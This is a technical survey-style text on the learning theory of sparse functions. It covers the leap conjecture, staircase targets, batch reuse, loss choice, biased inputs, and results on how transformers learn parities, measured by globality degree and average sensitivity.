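- The inputs are independent Gaussian numbers instead of bits. Products of Hermite polynomials, such as $z$, $z^2-1$ and $z^3-3z$, take the place of parities, because they are orthogonal for Gaussian inputs. A new variable counts towards the leap as many times as its degree, so $z_1z_2z_3$ and $z_1^3 - 3z_1$ both have leap 3.
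- SGD finishes training the first layer before it starts on the output weights.
- A projection after each step stops the first-layer weights from growing too large. The output can't fit the target while its own weights are frozen, so the gradient would otherwise keep pushing.
- The target is either a single product or a nested sum such as $z_1z_2 + z_1z_2z_3z_4z_5$, where each product extends the one before it by a leap of at least 2.

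For a product of $k$ variables, the first layer finds the support in about $d^{k-1}$ steps, ignoring logarithms. If training stops more than a logarithmic factor earlier, the weights have hardly moved, and in a narrow network no choice of output weights can fit the target. These results amount to a proof that the plateau exists and of how long it lasts. Only neurons whose random starting weights have the right combination of signs line up with the support. These are about half the neurons for one product and about a quarter for a sum of two products.

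For nested sums, the total number of steps is about $d^{L-1}$, as conjectured. The result for individual plateaus is weaker. With a fixed step size, the proof gives a wait of about $d^{(r+L)/2-1}$ steps for a term with $r$ new variables. If the leaps are 2 and then 4, the wait for the smaller one is about $d^2$ steps instead of the conjectured $d$. The step size has to be small enough for the hardest leap, which slows down the easy ones. Abbe and colleagues recover the shorter waits by changing the step size between leaps, but only if the leaps get larger as training goes on. Their simulation on bits matched the shorter waits even with a constant step size. They suspect that some mechanism in the joint training of both layers keeps the noise down, but their methods can't yet analyse it.

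The lower bounds in the same paper apply to learners that use correlational queries. To learn a function of leap $L$, these learners need computation of at least order $d^L$ for bits and $d^{L/2}$ for Gaussian inputs. A version of SGD provably succeeds on Gaussian inputs in total computing time $d^L$, which is above the lower bound. For bits, the lower bound has the expected exponent, $L$, but the SGD proof doesn't apply. The exponent is plausibly $L$ in both cases, and the simulations support this, but nobody has proved it.

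Query bounds also describe a family of functions with an unknown support, so they give no bound for a single known function. The full parity of all $d$ bits has only one possible support, so a query learner needs no queries to find it. Abbe and colleagues cite earlier work in which a regular network learns full parity efficiently if its first-layer weights start as random signs, but not necessarily if they start as Gaussian numbers. So the shape of the starting weights' distribution can matter, as well as their size.

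The leap also matters outside neural networks. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) studies a kernel method that repeatedly reweights the input coordinates. With slightly more than $d^p$ examples, the method needs only a constant number of rounds to learn the largest part of the target that has leap at most $p$. For $p = 1$ and the target $z_1 + z_2 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_3z_4z_5$, that part is the first three terms. Learning the last term takes more data because it adds two new bits. The number of examples an ordinary kernel method needs depends on the degree instead, so a method's ability to use what it has already found to direct its search seems to be what matters.

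### Training on the same examples again

These proofs all assume that every step uses fresh examples. For reused examples, Abbe and colleagues conjectured that the smallest number needed is $N \approx d^{\max(L/2,\,1)}$. Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024) disproved this for Gaussian inputs in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*. They showed that, for a broad class of targets, two gradient steps on the same batch of order $d$ examples give the first-layer weights a substantial overlap with the hidden directions, whatever the leap. Fitting the rest of the function then takes only order $d$ further examples.

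The gain arises because the first step makes the weights depend on each label $y$. This dependence is large enough to matter because an input $x$ has an overlap of about $d$ with itself but only about $\sqrt d$ with any other input. The second gradient on the same example therefore includes terms such as $y^2x$ and $y^3x$, whereas a fresh example would give only $y\,x$ and any information about the hidden directions already in the weights.

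The target $y = z^3 - 3z$, which has leap 3, shows why the extra terms help. The label is uncorrelated with the hidden variable, since $\mathbb{E}[y\,z] = 3 - 3 = 0$, but its cube is correlated with it, since $\mathbb{E}[y^3z] = 324$. In simulations with $d = 5{,}000$ and a batch of 15,000 examples, Dandi and colleagues found a clear overlap with the hidden direction after two steps on the same batch and none after two steps on fresh batches. At this leap, online SGD that takes one example per step needs on the order of $d^2$, or 25 million, examples.

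The general condition is that some function $F$ of the label satisfies $\mathbb{E}[F(y)\,z_i] \neq 0$. The condition fails for symmetric targets, because if $y$ stays the same when $z$ changes sign, as with a polynomial that has only even powers, then every $F(y)$ is uncorrelated with $z$. It also fails for products. Flipping the signs of $z_1$ and $z_2$ together leaves $z_1z_2z_3$ unchanged but reverses $z_1$, so $\mathbb{E}[F(y)\,z_1]$ equals its own negative and must be zero. The same argument works for the other two variables and for any longer product. For targets that are symmetric in all their hidden directions, Dandi and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps on a batch of order $d$ finds any of those directions. Their refutation therefore doesn't apply to the lone parity, for which the guess of $d^{k/2}$ examples may still be right.

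They note that smoothing the loss can also lower the exponent, without reusing examples. For a target with a single hidden direction, smoothing reduces the number of examples that online training needs from $d^{L-1}$ to $d^{\max(L/2,1)}$. The larger exponent applies to plain online SGD, and other gradient methods can do better on Gaussian inputs.

Dandi and colleagues' proof uses Gaussian inputs, but the informal argument only requires the network to see an example, or a close copy of it, more than once. They point out that real datasets contain many similar examples, so even a single pass may have some of the effect of reusing examples.

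### Changing the loss

With fresh examples, a different loss can have much the same effect. Joshi and colleagues redefine the leap so that it depends on the loss. A set of bits $U$ counts as detectable if

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[T(y)\prod_{i\in U} z_i\Big] \neq 0$$

for some function $T$ that the loss makes available. The leap is then the same minimum as before, taken over orderings of detectable sets instead of Fourier terms. Whether the learner uses correlational, statistical or gradient queries, the number of queries divided by $\tau^2$ has to be of order $d^{\text{leap}}$, and this is also enough.

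The available functions $T$ come from the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's prediction $u$. The derivative of the squared loss is proportional to $u - y$, so $T(y) = y$ and the definition gives the ordinary leap. The derivative of the absolute error $|u - y|$ is the sign of $u - y$, which as a function of $y$ is a step at $y = u$. If the label takes finitely many values, any function of it is a combination of such steps, which is why the absolute error is as powerful as statistical queries.

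The difference can be large, for example with

$$y = z_1z_2z_3z_4 + z_1z_2z_3 + z_1z_2z_4 + z_1z_3z_4.$$

The smallest terms have three bits, so the ordinary leap is 3. Now square the label. Each bit times itself is 1, which leaves

$$y^2 = 4 + 2\,(z_2 + z_3 + z_4 + z_2z_3 + z_2z_4 + z_3z_4).$$

The network can learn $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$ one at a time from the squared label, which leaves only $z_1$ to learn from the original label. With the absolute error, the leap falls to 1, and the expected number of steps at $d = 100$ falls from about 10,000 to about 100. Slightly unequal coefficients would remove any difficulty caused by the symmetry between $z_2$, $z_3$ and $z_4$. Joshi and colleagues show that the two leaps can be as far apart as 1 and $k - 1$, as they are in this four-bit example.

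They also extend the merged-staircase theorem. For uniform bits, leap 1 in the new sense determines whether online SGD with a given loss can learn the target from order $d$ examples. Their framework also measures how much learning in stages helps. An easy term only helps a learner that can change its queries after finding it. If a learner has to choose all its queries in advance, the complexity depends on the size of the smallest detectable set that contains the hardest bit. For the four-bit staircase, that bit is $z_4$ and the smallest set is the whole support, so the complexity goes back up to $d^4$.

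### Labels with only two values

Neither trick works for a parity, or for any other target whose labels are only +1 and −1, because statistical queries are no more powerful than correlational ones for such targets. Every function of such a label $y$ has the form $a + by$, and the constant $a$ has zero correlation with any parity of uniform bits. Joshi and colleagues confirm that for these targets the two kinds of query have the same detectable sets, and so the same leap.

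This matters for transformers because they usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the right answer. With two possible answers, the derivative of this loss with respect to the model's score is the predicted probability of +1 minus $(1+y)/2$. This derivative is linear in $y$, as it is for the squared loss, so using cross-entropy should not change the exponent for parities.

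If the label has more than two values and each value is a separate token, the derivative for token $c$ is the predicted probability of $c$ minus an indicator that equals 1 when $y = c$. Linear combinations of these indicators can express any function of the label. By the criterion of Joshi and colleagues, a transformer that outputs a sum of parities as one of several tokens should therefore benefit from the smaller leap, even if it never sees an example twice. An experimenter who switches from squared error to cross-entropy on a staircase-type target may unintentionally change its predicted difficulty.

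Reusing examples could still reduce the number needed to learn a parity, but it probably wouldn't reduce the computation. The query bound, applied to averages over $N$ examples, suggests that the number of full passes times $N$ should be at least of order $d^k$. For $k = 4$ and $d = 100$, a dataset of 10,000 examples would need about 10,000 passes. This is only a heuristic, because the bound doesn't strictly cover queries that all use the same sample.

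### Updates that use only the sign of the gradient

Practitioners usually train transformers with Adam and rarely with plain SGD. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Sign SGD, a simplified version for theory, moves every weight by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction.

For the four-bit parity at $d = 100$, sign SGD still needs a batch of about a million examples to reliably get the sign of a relevant weight's gradient right. Once the sign is right, the weight moves at full speed from the first step, even before the other relevant weights have grown. Training can therefore take far fewer updates, with a shorter plateau when counted in steps, but the number of examples stays at order $d^{k-1}$. A drawback is that sign SGD moves irrelevant weights just as far, in nearly random directions, even though their gradients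 are a hundred times smaller.

*Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that sign SGD can reach the statistical query lower bound on sparse parities. This takes computation of order $d^k$, the same exponent that the leap conjecture gives for total computing time, so sign-based updates match the expected limit but do not beat it. The conjecture's separate plateau lengths for mixed targets may fit sign SGD less well, because they come from a calculation in which small gradients mean slow movement.

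### Biased and correlated inputs

The assumption of uniform, independent bits is the one that matters most for parities. Suppose every bit has mean $\mu$ instead of 0. The covariance between a $k$-bit parity and one of its own bits is then

$$\mu^{k-1}(1-\mu^2),$$

while an irrelevant bit still has covariance zero. For $k = 4$ and $\mu = 0.5$ this is about 0.09, so a few hundred examples are enough to notice it. The parity has acquired single-bit terms, and its leap has fallen from 4 to 1.

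A very small bias changes little. At $\mu = 0.1$ the covariance is about 0.001, no more than the random starting weights already provide at $d = 100$. The bias starts to matter when it exceeds roughly $1/\sqrt d$. Long parities stay hard even with a larger bias. For $k = 10$ and $\mu = 0.5$ the covariance is about 0.0015, which takes nearly half a million examples to detect. The number of examples needed doesn't depend on $d$, but it grows exponentially with $k$.

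In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove that if the bits have random biases, most sparse functions have leap 1 with high probability. SGD on a network with one hidden layer then learns any sparse function of bits from at most order $d^2$ examples, whatever its leap on uniform inputs. They argue that hard functions are rare and that natural noise in data may explain part of the success of gradient training. On this view, the uniform distribution is a special case in which the single-bit coefficients of a parity are exactly zero.

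Only some of the inputs need to be biased. *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (2021) describes a result by Daniely and Malach in which the inputs are a mixture of uniform and biased inputs, all labelled by the same parity. Gradient descent on a network with one hidden layer learns this parity in a polynomial number of steps, even when $k$ grows like the tenth root of $d$, while kernel methods of polynomial size fail. The biased inputs can reveal the support, and the parity on that support also gives the labels of the uniform inputs.

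Correlations within the input can also create a staircase. Bardone and Goldt (2024), in *Sliding Down the Stairs*, train networks to tell pure Gaussian noise from inputs that also carry signals along two hidden directions. One direction shows up in the variances of the inputs, and a single neuron can learn it from about $d\log^2 d$ examples. The other shows up only in fourth-order statistics and takes about $d^3$ examples. The harder direction still needs about $d^3$ examples if the strengths of the two signals vary independently from input to input. If the strengths are correlated, about $d\log^2 d$ examples are enough for both directions, because progress on the easier one pulls the weights towards the harder one. Making the two directions overlap is not enough to help.

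In their simulations with a hidden layer of 512 neurons and $d = 128$, correlation let the network learn the hard direction after about ten thousand steps instead of about a million. It also removed the plateaus, leaving a smooth curve like the one they got on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. CIFAR-10 is a different task from learning a function of bits, but the resemblance suggests one reason plateaus are prominent in parity experiments and hard to see on natural data. Text has plenty of bias and correlation, so a high-degree rule in language need not behave like a parity of random bits.

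### From the proofs to transformers

Transformer training changes several of these conditions at once, and no theorem covers the combination. The table gives the expected effect of each change on its own. The entries on architecture and joint training are the most conjectural, and proofs about attention exist only for simplified models.

| Assumption in the proofs | Ordinary transformer training | Expected effect on the exponent |
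|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples at every step | Often several passes over the same data | Can fall to 1 for some real-valued targets; for parities, perhaps fewer distinct examples but no less computation |
| Squared loss | Cross-entropy over tokens | None with two labels; can fall to that of the statistical query leap with three or more |
| Plain SGD | Adam or a similar method | None for parities in the number of examples; fewer steps possible |
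| Uniform, independent inputs | Uniform bits in controlled experiments; biased and correlated tokens in text | None for uniform bits; often falls to that of leap 1 otherwise |
| Layers trained one after the other | All weights trained together | None in simulations of fully connected networks |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | Attention and many layers | None, if the conjecture extends to regular starting weights |
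| $k$ fixed while $d$ grows | Relevant part sometimes a large share of the input | The leap alone no longer predicts the cost |

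## What has been proved about transformers

The most direct proof about attention and parities covers only two hidden bits. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse XOR with Polylogarithmic Parameters* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) shows that a simplified transformer can find both bits in one step of gradient descent. This case is relatively easy, since the leap conjecture gives two bits the same order-$d$ training time as one. But the proof's main calculation shows how attention picks out positions, and a rough version of it also works for longer parities.

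### Two heads and two bits

Apart from a minus sign on both sides, the target is $z_1z_2$ and the model's output is

$$f(x) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^d \gamma_i x_i\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^d \tilde\gamma_i x_i\Big),$$

where $\gamma_i$ and $\tilde\gamma_i$ are the weights that the two attention heads put on position $i$. Each position has a fixed vector $v_i$ of $m$ random numbers, scaled to length 1. Each head has one trainable vector, its query $\theta$, which sets the weights through the softmax function:

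$$\gamma_i = \frac{\exp(v_i\cdot\theta)}{\sum_j \exp(v_j\cdot\theta)}.$$

The score of position $i$ is $v_i\cdot\theta$. The weights sum to one, so raising one position's score takes weight away from all the others. If one head puts all its weight on $z_1$ and the other on $z_2$, the output equals $z_1z_2$.

The first query starts as a random vector $\theta$ of length 1, and the second starts as $-\theta$. Both heads begin with nearly uniform attention, but if one gives slightly more weight to $z_1$ than to $z_2$, the other favors $z_2$ by the same factor. Without a difference like this, both heads could split their weight equally between the two bits. The output would then be $(z_1+z_2)^2/4 = (1+z_1z_2)/2$, which is 0 whenever the right answer is −1.

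The theorem requires $m$ to be at least $(\log d)^4$ and the step size to be at least $m^{3/2}d^2$. After one step, the squared error on every input is then at most $C d^{-c}$ for some positive constants, with a probability that approaches 1 as $m$ grows. Only the $2m$ numbers in the two queries are trainable. The fully connected networks in earlier proofs need at least on the order of $d$ parameters, because each input bit has its own weights in the first layer. The model uses fewer parameters than these networks only when $d$ is large, since $(\log d)^4$, with natural logarithms and no constant in front, is larger than $d$ until $d$ reaches about 5,500. Han and Ghoshdastidar also trained the model with $d$ from 4 to 512 and $m$ from 4 to 100, and the smallest $m$ that worked reliably grew roughly as $(\log d)^4$.

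"One step" means a step along the population gradient, the exact average over all possible inputs, which a finite sample can't supply. The prescribed step size is also very large, about 80,000 for $d = 30$ and $m = 20$, and Han and Ghoshdastidar use 2 as a more practical value. At the large step size, the softmax heads focused on separate hidden bits within a few passes over the data in nearly all of 50 runs. At the small one, they did so gradually. Two simplified forms of attention that theorists often substitute for softmax did much worse. One converged in only about half the runs, and the other mostly stayed at a loss of about 0.9. Proofs about simplified attention may therefore not carry over to softmax attention.

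### Why the gradient favours the right positions

Suppose both heads start with exactly uniform attention, so that every weight is $1/d$. The average loss is

$$1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y f] + \mathbb{E}[f^2].$$

The last term treats all positions alike, so it pushes every score by the same amount, and adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged. That leaves $\mathbb{E}[yf]$. Multiplying out $f$ gives terms $\gamma_i\tilde\gamma_j x_ix_j$, and the only ones that correlate with $z_1z_2$ contain exactly those two bits:

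$$\mathbb{E}[yf] = \gamma_1\tilde\gamma_2 + \gamma_2\tilde\gamma_1.$$

Raising the first head's score for $z_1$ by a small $\delta$ increases $\gamma_1$ by about $\delta/d$, so the gradient pushes this score up with a strength of about $2/d^2$. Raising the score of an irrelevant position only takes weight away from $z_1$ and $z_2$, so the gradient pushes that score down with a strength of $4/d^3$. At $d = 100$, these strengths are 0.0002 and 0.000004.

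In the actual model, the scores of a head can't move independently, because they all depend on the same query. Random vectors are only approximately orthogonal, so moving the query towards $v_1$ and $v_2$ also changes the other scores a little. These changes are about $\sqrt{(\log d)/m}$ times the size of the main effect, so $m$ has to grow with $d$ to keep them small. The large step then widens the gap between the scores until the softmax puts nearly all the weight on the two hidden positions.

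The formula for $\mathbb{E}[yf]$ also explains how the bits are divided between the heads. The push on the first head's score for $z_1$ is proportional to $\gamma_1\tilde\gamma_2$, and the push on its score for $z_2$ is proportional to $\gamma_2\tilde\gamma_1$. If the first head initially attends slightly more to $z_1$ and the second to $z_2$, the first product is larger, so the update widens the initial difference in each head. The difference between the pushes is only of order $1/(d^2m)$, so a clean split requires the extra factor of $m^{3/2}$ in the step size.

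Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that, for a finite dataset, $N \ge m\,d^4$ examples are enough for a single step. At $d = 100$ and $m = 60$ that is six billion examples, far more than fully connected networks need. They consider the bound loose, and their experiments support this. The number of examples needed grew roughly in proportion to $d$ when they took repeated steps on the same data, with $m = 60$ and $d$ between 40 and 600.

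A noise estimate gives the same growth. Each example's contribution to a score's gradient is the product of an attention weight, $1/d$, and the other head's average of $d$ random bits, which is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The noise per example is therefore of order $d^{-3/2}$, while the signal is of order $d^{-2}$. Because the noise is larger by a factor of $\sqrt d$, averaging it away takes about $d$ examples. Treating the noise as order 1 would instead give an estimate of about $d^4$ examples.

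### From two bits to k

The same estimate extends to $k$ hidden bits if the model has $k$ heads and multiplies their outputs. This extension is a heuristic worked out here, not a published theorem. Let all the heads start with uniform attention, so that each computes the plain average $\bar x$ of the $d$ bits. Apart from a common factor of $2/d$ and terms that affect all positions equally, one example pushes the score of position $i$ by

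$$y\,x_i\,\bar x^{\,k-1}.$$

As in a fully connected network, $y\,x_i$ is a parity of $k-1$ bits if $x_i$ is hidden and of $k+1$ bits if it is irrelevant. Expanding $\bar x^{\,k-1}$ gives $d^{k-1}$ products of bits, and $(k-1)!$ of them match the shorter parity, in different orders. The average push on a hidden bit's score is therefore

$$\frac{(k-1)!}{d^{k-1}}.$$

No product of $k-1$ bits can match the longer parity, so the average push on an irrelevant position's score is zero. The size of the push from any single example is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, because $\bar x$ is typically about $1/\sqrt d$. The number of examples needed is the square of the ratio of noise to signal:

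$$N \approx \left(\frac{d^{-(k-1)/2}}{d^{-(k-1)}}\right)^2 = d^{k-1},$$

up to a constant that depends on $k$. Working out the constants at $d = 100$ gives about 100 examples for two bits, 7,500 for three and 420,000 for four. These are the points where signal and noise are equal, and reliably telling 100 positions apart takes several times more.

The leap conjecture also gives the exponent $k-1$ for a lone parity. In a fully connected network, the signal is about $d^{-(k-1)/2}$ and the noise is of order 1. Uniform attention multiplies both by $d^{-(k-1)/2}$, which leaves their ratio unchanged. On this estimate, attention reduces the number of parameters but doesn't shorten the search.

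The estimate depends on the model multiplying its heads together, which builds the form of the answer into the network. If a single head instead feeds a smooth function $\varphi$, standing in for a feed-forward layer, the signal is still about $d^{-(k-1)}$, but the noise is proportional to the slope of $\varphi$ at zero and no longer shrinks with $d$. The same arithmetic then gives $d^{2(k-1)}$ examples. That figure is probably too high for a real transformer, which has many heads, starts with slightly uneven attention and trains its feed-forward layer as well. Still, the output layer evidently matters. In Han and Ghoshdastidar's experiments on three-bit parities, three heads with a fixed product converged quickly at both $d = 40$ and $d = 100$. Six heads with a trainable output layer converged in some runs at $d = 40$, but at $d = 100$ only with the largest $m$ they tried.

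A second gap is that the estimate ends once the heads have found the hidden positions. Each head must still settle on a different bit, and starting two queries in opposite directions has no obvious equivalent for three or more. The number of heads can also limit what a layer can represent. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, prove that one attention layer with a linear output can compute a $k$-bit parity with $k$ heads but not with $k-1$, however large or precise its vectors are. This is because with $k-1$ heads, the output has the same sign as a sum of terms that each depend on at most $k-1$ bits, and no such term correlates with the parity. With a feed-forward layer added, one head is enough.

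Other work gives some support for analyzing attention in terms of signal and noise. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), an experimental study of noisy parities, hypothesizes that attention finds the relevant positions quickly when the gradient's signal-to-noise ratio is high enough, but does not test this. Proofs for general $k$ exist for models that write out intermediate steps. Those in *Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (2025) rest on a similar gap between the gradients at relevant and irrelevant positions.

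### A logarithmic number of examples

An estimate of $d^{k-1}$ examples seems to contradict Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2021), in *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms*, who prove that the number of examples a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of $d$. Their proof counts how many meaningfully different functions an attention layer can compute if its weight matrices have limited norms. The covering number is the size of the shortest list of functions such that everything the layer can compute is within $\varepsilon$ of some function on the list, for every example in the data. With $N$ examples of $d$ tokens each, they show that

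$$\log(\text{covering number}) \;\lesssim\; \frac{B}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log(Nd),$$

where $B$ depends on the norms and the size of the vectors but not on $d$. Up to further logarithms, a network within the norm limits then has an error on new inputs within about $\sqrt{B\log(Nd)/N}$ of its error on the training data.

The dependence on $d$ is weak because softmax weights sum to one. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the layer's output changes by at most a fixed multiple of $\delta$, regardless of the number of positions. Sparse functions also fit within the norm limits. The attention weights need norms that grow only logarithmically with $d$, and the feed-forward weights need norms polynomial in $k$ for a parity, or about $2^k$ for an arbitrary function of $k$ bits. However, trainable positional embeddings can make the bound on the logarithm grow linearly with $d$.

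The bound applies to any weights that fit the data and stay within the norm limits, including weights set by hand after an exhaustive search for the support. It therefore gives no estimate of how long gradient descent takes to find such weights. If training memorises a small dataset using large weights, the network exceeds the norm limits and the guarantee no longer applies.

Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on ANDs and parities of three hidden bits. For AND, the number of examples needed grew more slowly than $d$. At $d = 400$, a transformer overfitted 100 examples but learned the rule from 200. AND has leap 1, so finding the support is easy, and the amount of information in the data can limit learning instead. For parities, they used fresh batches with $d$ = 10, 15 and 20, and accuracy jumped from chance to perfect. They point out that the gap between statistical and computational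 difficulty makes it hard to conclude much from sample counts for parities. They considered it an open question why gradient training succeeds on parities at all.

### Selecting tokens when the positions are given

Transformers have a proven advantage over fully connected networks on a related task. In *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the network receives $d$ tokens, each a vector of $p$ random Gaussian numbers, and a list of $k$ positions that changes from one example to the next. The network must output the average of the tokens at those positions.

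They prove that gradient descent on the population loss trains a one-layer transformer to solve this task with a width of about $p + k\log d$. The proof uses positional vectors drawn afresh throughout training and starts all trainable weights at zero. By symmetry, only two numbers then change during training, an overall output scale and the sharpness $C$ of the attention. The weight on each listed position is

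$$\frac{1}{k + (d-k)\,e^{-C}},$$

which rises from $1/d$ at $C = 0$ towards $1/k$ as $C$ grows.

A fully connected network of any depth needs at least $dp$ neurons in its first layer. With fewer, the first layer's output doesn't change along some direction in the input space. The correct answer depends on every direction, because any position may appear on the list, so the network must make errors. The guaranteed error can be small. For the sizes in the paper's experiments, $d = 200$, $k = 3$ and $p = 5$, a network one neuron short is proven to have a squared error of at least 0.0016, compared with 1.67 for always answering zero.

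This result shows that attention is good at looking up positions it is given. In a sparse parity, the positions are unknown and must be inferred from labels that don't correlate with any individual bit. The selection task avoids this difficulty because its answer correlates with each listed token separately. Its separation in width is therefore not evidence that transformers search for a hidden support any faster.

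### Globality degree

The leap is defined for functions of independent bits. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, propose a measure of difficulty for transformers that works for any distribution of tokens. The globality degree is the size of the smallest set $S$ of positions for which

$$I\big(x_S,\ \text{token counts};\ y\big) \;\ge\; d^{-c}$$

for some constant $c$. Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that the tokens in $S$ and the counts together reveal about the label. The counts record how often each token occurs in the whole input. They come free because a head with uniform attention can compute them immediately.

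Abbe and colleagues (2024) conjecture that a regular transformer can efficiently achieve weak learning if and only if the globality degree stays constant as $d$ grows. Weak learning means beating a trivial guess by at least an inverse power of $d$. A regular transformer has polynomial size, random Gaussian weights and positional embeddings, and attention in both directions. The embeddings must be random because an embedding that marked the hidden bits would reveal the answer. The conjecture excludes distributions in which a few inputs are so common that memorising them is enough.

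For a parity of $k$ bits, with $k$ at most $d/2$, the paper gives a globality degree of $k$, since any $k-1$ of the bits are independent of the label. The total number of −1s gives a little information about the label, but as $k$ grows this becomes smaller than any fixed power of $1/d$. The conjecture therefore implies that transformers can learn parities of any fixed size in polynomial time, but not parities of $\log d$ bits, for example. This agrees with the leap exponent, which is finite for fixed $k$ but grows with $k$. However, the conjecture only distinguishes polynomial time from anything longer, and doesn't give the exponent as the leap does.

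The paper's main example is the cycle task, where the input lists the edges of a graph and names two vertices. The graph is either one cycle of length $2\ell$, with the two vertices on opposite sides, or two separate cycles of length $\ell$, with one vertex in each. The network has to decide whether a path connects the two vertices. Any $\ell - 1$ edges look the same in both cases, so the globality degree is at least $\ell$.

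Abbe and colleagues trained GPT-2-style transformers with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters from scratch, on 512 fresh examples per step. The number of steps needed to reach 95% accuracy rose roughly exponentially with $\ell$. The smallest model failed at $\ell = 7$ and above, on graphs with as few as 14 vertices, even after 100,000 steps (about 51 million examples). But on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, a transformer passed 80% accuracy after about 2,000 steps. The paper presents evidence that the transformer used shortcuts, such as how many edges the named vertices have. These shortcuts need only a few tokens, so the random-graph task has a low globality degree.

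Their theorem proves the negative half of the conjecture for a variant with three cycles. The vertices come in layers of three, and the edges connect each layer to the next in a random order. Following the edges all the way round leads from each vertex either back to itself, which gives three cycles, or to another vertex in its layer, which gives one long cycle. Leaving out a single layer of edges removes all information about which case it is, much as leaving out one bit does for a parity. A regular transformer trained on this task by population gradient descent, with polynomial settings and limited numerical precision, fails to learn it even weakly. Earlier hardness proofs for parities rely on a large family of possible targets, whereas this theorem covers a single fixed distribution. The general conjecture remains unproven in both directions. Writing intermediate steps before the answer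 can lower a task's globality degree.

### Average sensitivity

Another measure starts from how easily the output changes. The average sensitivity of a function with values ±1 is the expected number of single-bit flips that change its output on a random input. In terms of Fourier coefficients $c_S$, it is

$$\mathrm{as}(f) = \sum_S c_S^2\,|S|,$$

which also extends the definition to functions with other values. For the full parity of all $d$ bits it is $d$, because every flip changes the answer.

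Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, prove that very sensitive functions sit in sharp minima of the loss. Attention averages over all $d$ positions, so flipping one bit moves an average by only about $1/d$. To compute full parity, the network has to turn that tiny change into a reversal of the output. It can do this through layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a standard size and so magnifies small differences when the vector's entries are almost equal. For fixed weight norms, the average squared magnification has to grow roughly as $\sqrt d$. This requires the entries to be very nearly equal, and small random changes to the weights push them apart.

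They measure sharpness by the average squared change in the output when a small random vector is added to the weights. As inputs get longer, the sharpness for a function with values ±1 is at least about

$$\frac{\mathrm{as}(f)}{d},$$

minus a term that is tiny for wide networks, and this holds however small the random vector is. For full parity the ratio is 1, so on long inputs even a minute change to the weights ruins the solution. In their experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, sharpness rose steadily with length for full parity. For majority, the first bit and the mean, it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. Transformers did sometimes learn the parity of 25 bits, and sharpness shot up at the moment the loss fell to zero.

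For a sparse parity the ratio is $k/d$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect difficulty with a parity of ten bits among a thousand, although the leap conjecture predicts a training time of $d^9 = 10^{27}$ steps. The two results are compatible because flat solutions may well exist for this parity even if training takes that long to find one. Hahn and Rofin stress that their theorem describes the loss landscape in the limit of long inputs, not the course of training.

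*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) gives explicit transformer weights for functions with $s$ Fourier terms of degree $D$ and shows that the sharpness of this solution is at most of order $sD^3$. It then uses a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of guarantee that is stronger for solutions that tolerate random changes to their weights. The bound applies to the test error of any network that fits the training data and has neither larger weights nor a sharper minimum than the explicit solution. The paper assumes that training finds such a network, which is plausible because the trained networks had weights and sharpness about a hundred times smaller than the explicit solution's. With 8,192 training examples, the gap between training and test error grew faster than linearly with the degree, and faster still when there were more terms.

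Applying the bound loosely gives $sD^3 = 4 \times 64 = 256$ for the four-bit staircase and 64 for the four-bit parity alone. By this measure the staircase is harder, whereas the leap predicts that it is easier. The bound assumes that training has already found a good fit, so it leaves out the search for one, which is where the staircase has its advantage. The difficulty of the search did show in the paper's experiments, where training converged only up to degree 5 and took many times longer at that degree than at lower ones.

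Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, consider the whole distribution of sensitivity across inputs instead of the average. They prove that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has low sensitivity on many inputs. A sparse parity has no input of sensitivity zero, because flipping a hidden bit always changes the answer. The same is true of a function that returns the first bit. Kövér and colleagues conclude that both are unlearnable. Majority, by contrast, has exponentially many inputs of sensitivity zero, and transformers learn it reliably. But their result is about one set of weights that has to work at every length. At a fixed length, transformers do learn to return the first bit, as they did in Hahn and Rofin's experiments. The result also treats a single bit and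 a ten-bit parity alike, so it can't be used to distinguish easy sparse functions from hard ones.

### Where the measures disagree

The table compares leap, globality degree and average sensitivity on five functions. AND is rescaled here to have the values ±1.

| Function | Leap | Globality degree | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse parity $z_1z_2\cdots z_k$ | $k$ | $k$ | $k$ |
| Full parity $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ | $d$, but outside the theory | 0, from the counts alone | $d$ |
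| Staircase with $k$ terms | 1 | 1 | $k(k+1)/2$ |
| AND of $k$ bits | 1 | 1 | $k/2^{k-1}$ |
| $z_1 + z_1z_2\cdots z_k$ | $k-1$ | 1 | $k+1$ |

The measures disagree most clearly on full parity. The number of −1s in the input determines the answer, so full parity is efficiently learnable according to the globality conjecture. But its average sensitivity is the maximum possible, and Hahn and Rofin cite a series of experiments in which transformers had trouble learning it. Those experiments count against globality as a practical guide here, but they don't refute the conjecture, which allows any polynomial training time. The leap is of little use for this function because the theory assumes a small hidden support, and full parity depends on every input bit.

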